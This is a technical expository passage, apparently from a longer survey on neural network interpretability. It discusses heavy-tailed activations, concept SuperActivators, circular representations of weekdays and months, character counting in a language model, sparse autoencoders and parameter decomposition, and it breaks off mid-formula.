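Real networks often have no clear line between active and inactive elements. Activations fall gradually from a few strong values to many weak ones, as in the halving series from the earlier example with eight units. The phrase "gradient tail" could describe this, but it has no settled technical meaning. If "gradient" means a gradual slope, the phrase describes the distribution of activations. In machine learning, however, a gradient is usually the rate at which the output or the loss (the error that training reduces) changes with each activation. A gradient tail would then be the tail of the distribution of these rates. Both distributions can be measured, and their tails can contain different units.

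"Tail" is also ambiguous. Below, it refers to the statistical sense, the few extreme values of a distribution, rather than the many weak values in the long tail of a ranked list.

### Normal, exponential and power-law tails

A tail is heavier if values become rarer more slowly as they increase. Suppose 1% of a layer's activations exceed 1. The table shows how many exceed 2 and 10 if the tail follows a normal distribution centred on zero, an exponential distribution or a power law.

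| Tail | Share above t falls like | Above 2 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | exp(−t²/2σ²) | 1 in 610,000 | practically none |
| Exponential | exp(−t/s) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Power law, α = 2 | t^(−α) | 1 in 400 | 1 in 10,000 |

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Some papers give the exponent of the density instead, which is larger by one. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the usual central limit theorem fails. Sums of many independent values with a tail index below 2 keep a power-law tail with the same index instead of approaching a normal distribution.

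A power law can therefore fall between true sparsity and a normal distribution. If magnitudes follow a power law, the i-th largest is roughly proportional to i^(−1/α). The next table shows the share of the energy (the sum of squares) in the ten largest values, calculated with this formula.

| Tail index α | Share of the top ten among 1,000 values | Among 1,000,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
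| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 39% | 20% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.25% |

When α is well below 2, ten values describe the whole list almost perfectly, however long it is, even though no value is exactly zero. As α approaches zero, a single value accounts for nearly everything, as in a strictly sparse list. With α = 4 and 1,000 values, the top ten account for about as much as they would in draws from a normal distribution. The tail index therefore measures the degree of sparsity without a threshold for "active". But a real layer has finitely many finite activations, so the index only describes how well a power law fits over some range.

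### Fits to language models

In January 2023, Beren Millidge and Eric Winsor described activations in GPT-2 models as nearly Gaussian with outliers. A follow-up in late 2024 fitted several distributions to the residual streams of three GPT-2 models and three Pythia models (a family of open research models) on 24,000 generated sentences. The logistic distribution and its close relatives, which have exponential tails, fitted best in 85% of Pythia cases. The t-distribution, which has power-law tails, fitted best in 7% of Pythia cases and 37% of GPT-2 cases. In those Pythia cases, its tail index was between 2 and 3.7.

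These fits treated all the coordinates of a vector as draws from one distribution, and pooling them this way can create heavy tails. Suppose every coordinate is normal, but half have a standard deviation of 1 and half of 3. The pool then has a reduced kurtosis of 1.9, compared with 0 for each coordinate and 1.2 for a logistic distribution. The pooled distributions also had small extra peaks on both sides of the main one, which could come from a few coordinates whose typical values differ from the rest. So the fits don't show that any one coordinate has a heavy tail, though single neurons sometimes do. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and others found roughly exponential tails for neurons that detect curves in an image network.

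In the newer measurements by Jin and colleagues, the top 5% of a Qwen model's coordinates held 57% of the energy, about twice the share in a normal distribution. The share would be 35% in a logistic distribution and about 58% in a t-distribution with a tail index of 3. The measured share could reflect a power law, but it would also result if one coordinate held 40% of the energy and the others were normally distributed.

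The second possibility is realistic, because many language models have a few enormous activations. Mingjie Sun and others reported in 2024 that some were thousands of times larger than the typical activation in the same layer. They appeared at a few fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token, and had almost the same value whatever the text was. Setting them to zero ruined the models' predictions, but replacing them with their average values did almost no harm. The network therefore depends on these activations, even though they carry hardly any information about the input. Changes to the architecture can make such outliers much smaller, so they aren't inevitable in how networks represent things.

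Less extreme values can be informative. Another experiment on the same six models tested whether a sentence's subject and style could be identified from the sizes of the activations alone, ignoring which coordinate each came from. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and ranges from 0 to 1. Many scores for the ten subjects were between 0.2 and 0.35, compared with about 0.1 for guessing. Japanese text was much easier to identify. Using only the small peaks in the tails raised the average score by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for styles in four models, but failed almost completely in the two smaller Pythia models. The sizes of extreme values carry some information, but these scores are too low to suggest that they carry most of it.

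### The highest scores mark a concept

A long tail can also appear across the tokens of a text or image, rather than across the coordinates of one state. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied such tails along concept vectors, which are directions associated with labelled concepts such as "car" or "joy". They scored each token for a concept by taking the dot product of its activation vector with the concept vector. They then compared the scores of tokens labelled as showing the concept with those of tokens from samples that did not contain it.

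Scores for tokens with and without a concept overlap heavily. Scores for tokens without the concept are roughly normal and centred on zero. In the early layers, tokens with the concept have similar scores. In later layers, some of them score far above the rest, but even in the best layer for the OpenSurfaces images, only about 40% of tokens with the concept exceed the 98th percentile of tokens without it. In one photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, tokens on the dog scored fairly high for "person", and many tokens on the car scored no higher for "car" than the background did.

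Most images with a concept contain at least one token above the 98th percentile, but that isn't enough to detect the concept, because by definition 2% of tokens without the concept exceed it too. An image with 256 such tokens would have about five above the 98th percentile on average. Goldberg and colleagues therefore tuned a threshold for each concept on separate data and predicted that the concept was present if at least one token exceeded it. They call these tokens SuperActivators. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, using concept vectors from linear probes. The first three data sets are images and the last three are text.

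| Data set | Average over tokens | Summary token | Asking the model | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The highest token gave the best result on all six, by up to 0.14. Goldberg and colleagues found similar gains with the image model CLIP ViT-L/14 and the text model Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and a summary of the work on the site DebugML also lists Gemma-2-9B. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of tokens with the concept exceeded the threshold. Lowering the threshold caught more tokens with the concept but also too many without it.

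This peak would appear even without a heavy tail, although Goldberg and colleagues take it as evidence that the reliable signal lies only in the extreme tail. Suppose each image has 256 tokens with independent scores, and half of the images have 50 tokens that show the concept. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.8 for tokens that show the concept and 0 for the others. About 40% of the tokens with the concept then score above the 98th percentile of the others, as in the OpenSurfaces data. Detecting the concept from an image's highest-scoring token works best with a threshold that only about 6% of tokens with the concept exceed, because at a lower threshold too many images without the concept have at least one token above it by chance.

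In this example, averaging over all the tokens would work even better, but in the experiments it did worse. This counts against a uniform shift, though not decisively, because real tokens in one image aren't independent. The measured distributions are better evidence, because they show a small group of tokens shifting while most stay where they are.

The result also depends on the kind of concept vector. For features from sparse autoencoders, detection worked about equally well with narrow and broad tails. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's training has already removed much of the weak activity.

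A reliable tail helps us check whether a known concept is present, but it doesn't show what an unknown direction means. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, criticises testing neuron descriptions on only the inputs with the highest activations, because the results are unreliable. For example, the inputs that activated the dog unit described earlier most strongly were unrepresentative.

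### Why the tail grows with depth

Goldberg and colleagues explain the tail by attention heads that both read and write along the concept vector. (A head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in each layer.) In the simplest case, token i's score sᵢ changes from one layer to the next by

sᵢ → sᵢ + λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

where the weights wᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ) and add up to 1 for each i, and λ and γ are positive constants. A token with a high score attends more to other tokens with high scores, so it receives a larger addition. The gap between two tokens is multiplied by 1 + λγV, where V is an average variance of the scores under the attention weights. Every gap therefore grows. The gaps at the top grow faster if the weighted scores are positively skewed, meaning that a few are much higher than the rest.

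For example, take ten tokens with one score of 2, one of 1 and eight of 0, and let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. After one layer, the scores are about 2.97, 1.57 and 0.3. Applying the same head twice more gives these growth rates:

| Layer | Growth of the gap between the top two tokens | Growth of the gap between the second token and the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 27% |
| 2 | 63% | 64% |
| 3 | 4% | 85% |

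At first, the gap between the highest token and the others grows. By the third layer, the top two tokens both attend almost entirely to the highest one, so they receive nearly the same addition and the gap between them hardly grows. The theory therefore predicts a tail for only a limited number of layers, a number that depends on the strengths of the heads. Goldberg and colleagues argue that noise and gradual change across layers delay this levelling off in real models.

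To test the explanation, they looked for heads with positive alignment along the concept vector in both reading and writing. They found some for every concept in every model, but this is weak evidence because about a quarter of heads would qualify if their alignments were random and independent. Stronger support comes from removing the qualifying heads, which reduced the gap between the tail and the other tokens more than removing random heads did. The theory still assumes the initial skew without explaining it, and it treats the effects of other heads and the MLPs as limited noise.

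The equation treats high and low scores symmetrically. If every score changes sign, the attention weights stay the same and every addition changes sign too. Tokens with a few very negative scores would therefore develop a tail at the low end.

### Responses with two tails

The low end of a neuron's response range carries meaning in the visual cortex. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) measured the skewness of neurons' responses to natural images. Skewness is the mean of ((r − r̄)/σ)³, where r is a neuron's response to an image, r̄ its mean response and σ the standard deviation of its responses. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0 and an exponential one has 2. The median was 0.87 for 219 neurons in V4, an intermediate area of the macaque visual cortex. In public data, it was 1.17 for V1, an early area, 0.41 for V4 and 0.69 for IT, a later area. In the image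 network ResNet50, the median skewness of units rose with depth, from 0.99 in an early layer to 2.06 in a middle one and 4.43 in a late one.

These numbers alone don't establish two tails, because a uniform distribution has a skewness of 0 and no tails. The comparison with ResNet50 also uses activations after ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This raises the skewness of a normal distribution centred on zero from 0 to 1.64.

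The better evidence comes from Gondur and colleagues, who trained models to predict the responses of individual V4 neurons. They ran 500,000 images through each model, selected the ten with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest, and showed these images to a monkey. A typical neuron's median response was at the 98.5th percentile of its responses to random images for the images chosen for high responses, and at the 5.5th percentile for those chosen for low responses. These "anti-preferred" images pushed firing below the level for a blank grey screen, so the absence of a preferred feature can't fully explain the low responses.

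Models trained on both a neuron's preferred and anti-preferred images predicted its responses to new random images better than models trained only on its preferred images. People also used the anti-preferred images when inferring what a neuron responds to, but not when inferring what a unit in an artificial network responds to. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a similar arrangement in macaque V1 and V4 and in mouse visual cortex. Many neurons had one feature that raised their firing from an elevated baseline and another that lowered it, and firing varied roughly linearly between the two.

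Artificial units may have a one-sided tail partly because of ReLU and noise. Bricken and colleagues trained networks with noise, which kept units below ReLU's threshold most of the time. They say a neuron benefits from activating far above zero when its feature is present, because noise can't easily switch it off there. This produces many silent responses and a long tail of strong ones. A direction in the residual stream has no such threshold, so someone who looks only at its high end may miss half of what it distinguishes.

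### Activation times gradient

A strong activation matters to the output only if later layers respond to it. The gradient ∂y/∂rᵢ gives the rate at which an output y changes with the activation rᵢ. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how much y would fall if unit i were switched off:

y − y(rᵢ = 0) ≈ rᵢ · ∂y/∂rᵢ

Suppose an output is the weighted sum y = 0.1r₁ + 2r₂ + 5r₃.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient |
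|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

Unit 2 contributes 6 of the total output of 8, although unit 1 has the strongest activation and unit 3 has the largest gradient. Over 90% of the activations' energy is concentrated in unit 1, which contributes only an eighth of the output.

The estimate is exact here because the output is a weighted sum. If the next step caps the output at 4, a small change to any unit has no effect, so all three gradients are zero, even though switching off unit 2 would lower the output from 4 to 2. The effect also depends on what value replaces the activation. For the enormous activations that Sun and others studied, replacing them with zero has a large effect, while replacing them with their average has almost none. Researchers use the gradient estimate to trace circuits in large models because it takes much less computation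 than switching off each unit in turn.

In 2019, Saphra and Lopez compared how concentrated activations and gradients were in the two-layer recurrent network described earlier. For each target word (the word the model had to predict), they computed the ratio L2/L1 for the top layer's activations and for the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. Frequent target words had more concentrated gradients, and the effect grew during training. According to the abstract, frequent words also had dispersed activations, but the main text reports no correlation between activation sparsity and target frequency. In either case, concentrated activations cannot explain the concentrated gradients.

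The gradients were also more concentrated for function words, such as "the" and "of", than for content words of similar frequency. Saphra and Lopez suggest that a few specialised units may handle common words. Confident predictions of common words could also make most of their gradients small, but the total size of the gradient was at most slightly lower for frequent words.

Another explanation is possible. In a standard language model, the gradient at the top layer is

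Σ p_w u_w − u_target

where p_w is the predicted probability of word w and u_w is the vector of weights from the top layer to that word's output. The gradient contains the target word's own output vector. If "the" has an output vector with a few large entries, its gradients will tend to be concentrated too, whatever units the model used to predict it. Saphra and Lopez also measured the gradient without multiplying it by the activation. So their result shows where a change would most affect the loss, which need not be where the prediction came from.

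### Other heavy tails

The noise in training may also be heavy-tailed. Training usually estimates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights from a small random batch of examples, and the noise is the difference between this estimate and the gradient for all the data. In 2019, Umut Şimşekli and others argued that this noise has a heavy tail, which would mean that training occasionally takes very large steps, but other researchers have disputed this. The noise may influence which weights training finds, but it is absent once the weights are fixed and does not show what a particular activation pattern represents.

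Trained weight matrices can also have heavy-tailed spectra. For a weight matrix W, the spectrum is the list of eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the factors by which W stretches inputs along certain perpendicular directions. Hou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ActTail*, fit a power law to the density of the largest eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, using the Hill estimator:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λₖ₊₁)

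The sum runs over the k largest eigenvalues. The estimate depends on the cut-off k. For the eigenvalues 8, 4, 2 and 1, α is 1.72 with k = 3 and 1.96 with k = 2. Here α is the exponent of the density, and the tail index is α − 1.

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney theorize that heavier-tailed spectra indicate stronger learned structure. Hou and colleagues, who drop weak activations to save computation, therefore remove fewer inputs from matrices with a smaller exponent α. (One sentence in their theoretical section gives the opposite rule, but their formula and the rest of the paper match the rule given here.) With 80% of inputs removed overall, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 28.4, compared with 36.4 when they removed the same share from every matrix and 5.1 for the full model. At 60%, the difference was small (5.86 against 5.94). The exponent may help to decide how many activations to keep,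 but it can't identify what they represent, because rotating a matrix's inputs and outputs leaves the spectrum unchanged. Such a rotation can also make the individual weights look normally distributed, even if the spectrum has a very heavy tail.

Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu, Kenneth Harris and others reported another power law, in the visual cortex of mice, in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019). They recorded about 10,000 neurons while the mice saw nearly 3,000 natural images, and used principal components analysis to find perpendicular patterns of joint activity, ordered by how much variance each explains. The variance of the n-th pattern was proportional to 1/n. If this held exactly for 1,000 patterns, the first ten would explain 39% of the variance, and the other 990 would form a long tail explaining the rest. The law still held after they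 removed the corresponding power law from the images.

Quanta Magazine's *A Power Law Keeps the Brain's Perceptions Balanced* explains their interpretation. If the variances fell more slowly, fine details would have so much weight that a tiny change in an image could completely change the response. If they fell faster, the responses would carry less detail. The observed rate may therefore give the most detailed code that still responds smoothly. Simpler images with fewer dimensions gave a steeper decline, as this account predicts.

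The exact exponent is hard to measure. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* describes the statistical problems that arise when recordings are noisy and have more neurons than trials. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to one in macaques, but from only 166 neurons. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalyzes the mouse data and reports an effective dimension of about 150, which agrees with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are now the variances of the patterns. An exact 1/n law over 2,800 patterns would give a ratio of only 44, so the law probably doesn't hold equally well for all the patterns.

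This spectrum describes how responses to many images vary together, so a population can have exactly the same spectrum even if every neuron's responses are normally distributed rather than heavy-tailed. Rotating the axes doesn't change the variances, so a code with one neuron for each feature and a code with every feature spread over all 10,000 neurons could both follow the 1/n law.

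## Views on which none of these descriptions is enough

Local, distributed, sparse and heavy-tailed descriptions are all about which units or directions are active and how strongly. Some researchers think the meaning is instead in the shape that activations form across many inputs, such as a circle or a twisting curve. Others think that activations alone can't determine what a pattern means, whatever their shape, because that depends on how later layers use it.

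### Why the days of the week need a circle

Suppose a model stored the day of the week along one direction, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6. This would distinguish the days but put Sunday six steps from Monday, although they are neighbours in the calendar. Seven distinct points on a line can't be arranged so that all neighbouring days are the same distance apart, but seven points on a circle can. If day number α is at (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), each day is 0.87 from both of its neighbours, and adding two days means turning by 103 degrees, whatever the starting day.

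Not everything that takes up two dimensions is a two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, such as the latitude and longitude of places, or parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog with a direction each. A circle can't be split in either way. If the cosine is 0.5, the sine can only be 0.87 or −0.87, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

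Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible the activations are. One measure is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. By their formula, a perfect circle scores about 22%, the seven corners of a heptagon score 29%, and points divided equally between two crossing lines score at least 50%.

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. Suppose an autoencoder has three elements for a circle, pointing 120 degrees apart. Reconstructing a point halfway between two of them takes both at full strength, which gives the code an L1 norm of 2. An element pointing straight at that point would reduce the norm to 1, so the sparsity penalty favours many elements spread around the circle. They grouped elements with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked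 at the shapes. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups represented the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined score of irreducibility. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

### What patching the circle showed

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 questions about months, they got 125 and 143 right. The intervention worked as follows:

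1. Take the activations at the day token, reduce them to their five main components, and train a linear map from these to the positions of the days on a circle.
2. Replace the circle coordinates with those of another day, and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all the prompts.
3. Measure how far the model's answer shifts towards the one that fits the new day.

In early layers, this had nearly the same effect as replacing the whole activation. When Engels and colleagues moved the point to other positions in the plane, the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

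The experiment shows that the plane contains enough information for later layers to compute the day. It is weaker evidence that the days lie on a circle, because the map was fitted to a circle. Even if the days had seven unrelated directions, such a map could recover about five sixths of a circle's variance on average. The circle is probably real, though, because the autoencoder's plane, which nobody had fitted to the calendar, worked almost as well, and the circle also appears in the main components of the activations.

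It is less clear whether models calculate with the circles. GPT-2 has them too, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than turning August by 180 degrees on a circle. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps rather than every 12, which suits ordinary decimal addition. This is compatible with the patching results, because changing the month that goes into a calculation changes the answer whichever method the model uses.

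### Seven states or a continuous ring

If the circle represents time, the points between Monday and Tuesday should mean something. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

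They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute, while an equally large change along a direction outside the circle changed the predicted time by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not by position between the days on the circle.

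Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. Gupta and colleagues found that activations for mixtures such as "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday" stayed close to the angle of one of the two days and moved inwards, by 21 to 27% for an even split. Averaging the two days would have made the activation point at Tuesday, at 62% of the circle's radius.

Moving the activation around the circle at a steady rate in layer 2 changed the output slowly near each day and quickly in between. Moving it in layer 28, close to the output, gave smoother changes, which may explain why earlier experiments suggested a continuous ring. Part of the step pattern comes from the output words for the days, but some of it remained without them. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding separate states, since there are only seven. We can't tell from these results whether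 colours or temperatures behave the same way.

### A circle made of one-dimensional features

A circle can also arise from ordinary features with one direction each. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, so neighbours tended to occur together. The best way to compress such data into two dimensions is to give feature i the direction (cos 30i°, sin 30i°).

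Suppose the features are months and both January and February are present. The reading along January's direction is 1 + cos 30° = 1.87, and the reading along July's is −1.87. Overlap between directions is harmful when features are unrelated, but here it makes the presence of one month count as evidence for its neighbours. Autoencoders with a ReLU formed the circle when they had fewer than six hidden dimensions. With six to ten, they arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve they gave each feature its own dimension.

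The months also formed a circle in a larger autoencoder. Its input recorded which of 10,000 words occurred in a Wikipedia passage, and it compressed this record into 1,000 numbers. "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of "December" helped the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas". A linear decoder recovered 98% of the variance of the month features. The circle is an arrangement of twelve one-dimensional features, so the network need not represent an angle.

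Prieto and colleagues don't claim that every such shape arises in this way. They distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there, from value-coding features, which hold a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. They trained one network to predict which of two American cities lies further north or east. No pair of cities appeared twice, so correlations between cities can't explain what it learned. A linear probe could read the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.98. Removing everything but the coordinates from the activation lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing the coordinates lowered it to 22%.

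Several observations could tell the two accounts apart in a language model:

- **Two values at once.** Presence features can add up when several things are present, while a single angle has only one value.
- **Intermediate values.** If the model represents a quantity, the points between known values should occur on real inputs and have intermediate effects.
- **More room.** A circle that results from compression should weaken as the layer gets wider. A circle that the model needs for a calculation should remain.
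- **Later computation.** If the model uses an angle, later layers should do something to it that depends on the angle, such as rotating it.

For weekdays and months, the missing intermediate values and the decimal addition are both evidence against representation by a continuous angle. The models' behaviour on uncertain days doesn't fit a simple sum of presence features either, so the models may convert such inputs into one preferred day.

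### How a model counts characters

The best evidence that a model computes with a curve comes from predicting line breaks. Much text on the internet has a fixed maximum line width, so a language model has to predict where each line will end. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it must count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this with text wrapped at widths of 15 to 150 characters.

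Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. A single direction therefore does not fully describe how the model represents the count, even though a linear probe could predict it with an R² of 0.985. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold because one number, the count, fixes the position on it. A straight line would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts, while a separate dimension for each count would take 150 dimensions.

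The curve also makes comparison easy. Suppose that each character corresponds to 2 degrees on a circle, so a width of 50 sits at 100 degrees. An attention head can rotate the current count forward by 10 degrees, the equivalent of five characters, before comparing it with the width. The match is then

cos(2° × (count + 5 − 50))

which peaks at a count of 45, when five characters remain. The same rotation works for every width. If both numbers lay on a single direction, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without a peak at any particular difference.

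The weights of several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku perform such rotations. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's transformation, each count was almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width. In the circle example, the match at 40 characters is still 0.98, so one head gives a blurred estimate. The real curve has extra bends that sharpen the match, and the model combines several heads with different offsets. One head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads' combined output distinguished the two.

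Layers near the end of the network represent the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real data, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

Two interventions support the account. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters and a limit of 50, so the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Gurnee and colleagues replaced only the six-dimensional part of the activation that holds the count with the average for another count, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break. They also noticed that some counting heads attend to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to code. When they inserted "@@" into the prompt, those heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted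 the line break reliably. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only moderate effects.

This evidence goes further than the weekday experiments because it includes the weights that act on the curve. It still concerns one task in one model, and Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

A neat curve also doesn't guarantee good performance. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a model to place character counts on an ideal helix raised the fit to the helix from an R² of 0.69 to 0.93 and improved the model's line breaks, but left an error of 7.3 characters. Fine-tuning on line breaking itself hardly changed the fit (0.73) but left an error of 4.6 characters.

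### How sparse dictionaries divide a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by using sparse features, after probing without them had made little progress. Ten features covered the whole range of counts. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two features were active, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but they prefer the curve where they can find it, because a list of features makes the computation look more complicated than it is.

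Ten features for one curve would be a convenient result, but other autoencoders divide curves less neatly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as years, temperatures and colours. They distinguish three outcomes:

| Outcome | How the elements represent the curve |
|---|---|
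| Capture | The same small group is active everywhere, and its strengths give the position |
| Shattering | Different elements cover separate stretches |
| Dilution | Many redundant elements with overlapping ranges share the work |

On artificial data with known shapes, the autoencoder captured the shapes best when it used about four active elements, the number of shapes that each data point combined. In Llama, the autoencoders showed dilution, since they needed many more elements to rebuild a curve well than the curve has dimensions. Among the elements that responded to years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

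This may explain why changing a single element often has erratic effects, because the change pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. It also makes the curves hard to find, because elements on the same curve need not point in similar directions. Grouping elements by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can therefore fail. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted a model of which elements tend to switch on together or exclude each other. The model recovered the known groups for temperature and colour, and also found a curve for degrees of measurement error in scientific text. However, they compared the grouping methods on only three concepts, with three elements each.

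Activations that lie on curves could still be sums of one-dimensional features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is a sum of a few such features with non-negative values. A flat circle centred on zero doesn't fit their assumptions, because producing it with non-negative values takes at least three directions. Three directions in a plane are always linearly dependent, and their condition for reading features back forbids this. But the weekday activations also vary in overall intensity, so Engels and colleagues describe their shape as closer to a cone. A cone spans three dimensions, and three independent directions placed around it can produce every point on it.

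However, the curve doesn't determine those three directions. Rotating all three together around the cone's axis would describe the activations equally well. Peng and colleagues' proof that the features are unique doesn't cover this case, because it requires features to occur in all combinations and with varied strengths. Describing the curve itself avoids this arbitrary choice of directions.

### Structure in the data or in the model

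A deeper objection applies to both curves and sparse features. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue that methods that decompose only the activations tend to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Activations inherit structure from the data, and a method that looks for a short description of them will pick up this structure whether or not the model uses it.

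Suppose a layer has two units, and its activation is (3, 1) for half of the inputs and (1, 3) for the rest. A sparse dictionary with two elements, one for each kind of input, can describe this perfectly. But if the next layer only adds the two numbers, it gets 4 in both cases, so which element is active makes no difference to the rest of the model's computation.

An ordinary intervention could miss the mistake. Removing the active element would change the sum from 4 to 0, so the element would seem to matter. Replacing one element with the other is a better test, because the sum stays at 4. But this shows only that the difference between the elements doesn't affect the next layer. In a transformer, later layers also read the residual stream, and one of them might use that difference.

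The circle of months is a realistic example. Prieto and colleagues found it by applying principal components analysis to records of which month names occurred in each passage, before any network had processed them. A circle in a model's activations may therefore reflect how people write about months, so it is not by itself evidence that the model calculates with angles.

One reply to this objection is that a language model's task is to predict text, which often requires using the structure in the text. Peng and colleagues also report that dictionaries trained on different texts share 26–59% of their directions, so the quirks of one data set can't explain all of them. Transcoders, which Shi and colleagues describe as extending sparse reconstruction from activations to the computation of a sublayer, partly answer the objection because their elements have to predict what the sublayer does. But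 training a transcoder still selects the elements that give the sparsest description on the training data.

### Information without an element of its own

Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether everything a network has learned or uses corresponds to a feature. A system can behave according to a rule without having any part that represents the rule, so a complete list of features might not fully explain the model.

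The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that, according to a rival of its designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description can help predict the program's moves even though the program contains no such rule. For example, a program that prefers positions in which its pieces can reach many squares will tend to bring its queen out early, because a queen in the open can reach more squares than any other piece. No part of the program has to switch on to represent this tendency.

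In a similar case from the counting study, some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimate the length of a line by multiplying the number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and then correcting for longer or shorter tokens. This average is built into the weights and is the same for every input, so no element has to become active to represent it, and a method that looks for differences between activations would not find it.

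Widening the definition of a feature to include weights would make such a fact a feature, but then a list of the elements active on an input would no longer be a complete account of the information the model uses. The argument is compatible with many features having their own directions.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which contain the computation, instead of the activations. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others proposed the first version in January 2025. It writes the network's weights as a sum of pieces,

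W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and trains the pieces to meet three conditions. Together they must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be simple, which roughly means that it reads from and writes to few directions.

In the toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions, the first weight matrix has five columns, one for each feature's direction. If the matrix is split into two rows, one for each hidden unit, the model needs both on almost every input. If it is split into columns, an input with only the third feature needs only the third column. The split into columns therefore scores better under the method, which recovered one piece for each of the five features in the experiment. The method also separated the computations of a toy network that handled 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, including a version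 in which the computations were spread over two layers.

The original method was slow and sensitive to its settings. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a version called stochastic parameter decomposition. Each piece now reads one direction and writes one, and a small extra network estimates how important the piece is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

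m = g + (1 − g) · r

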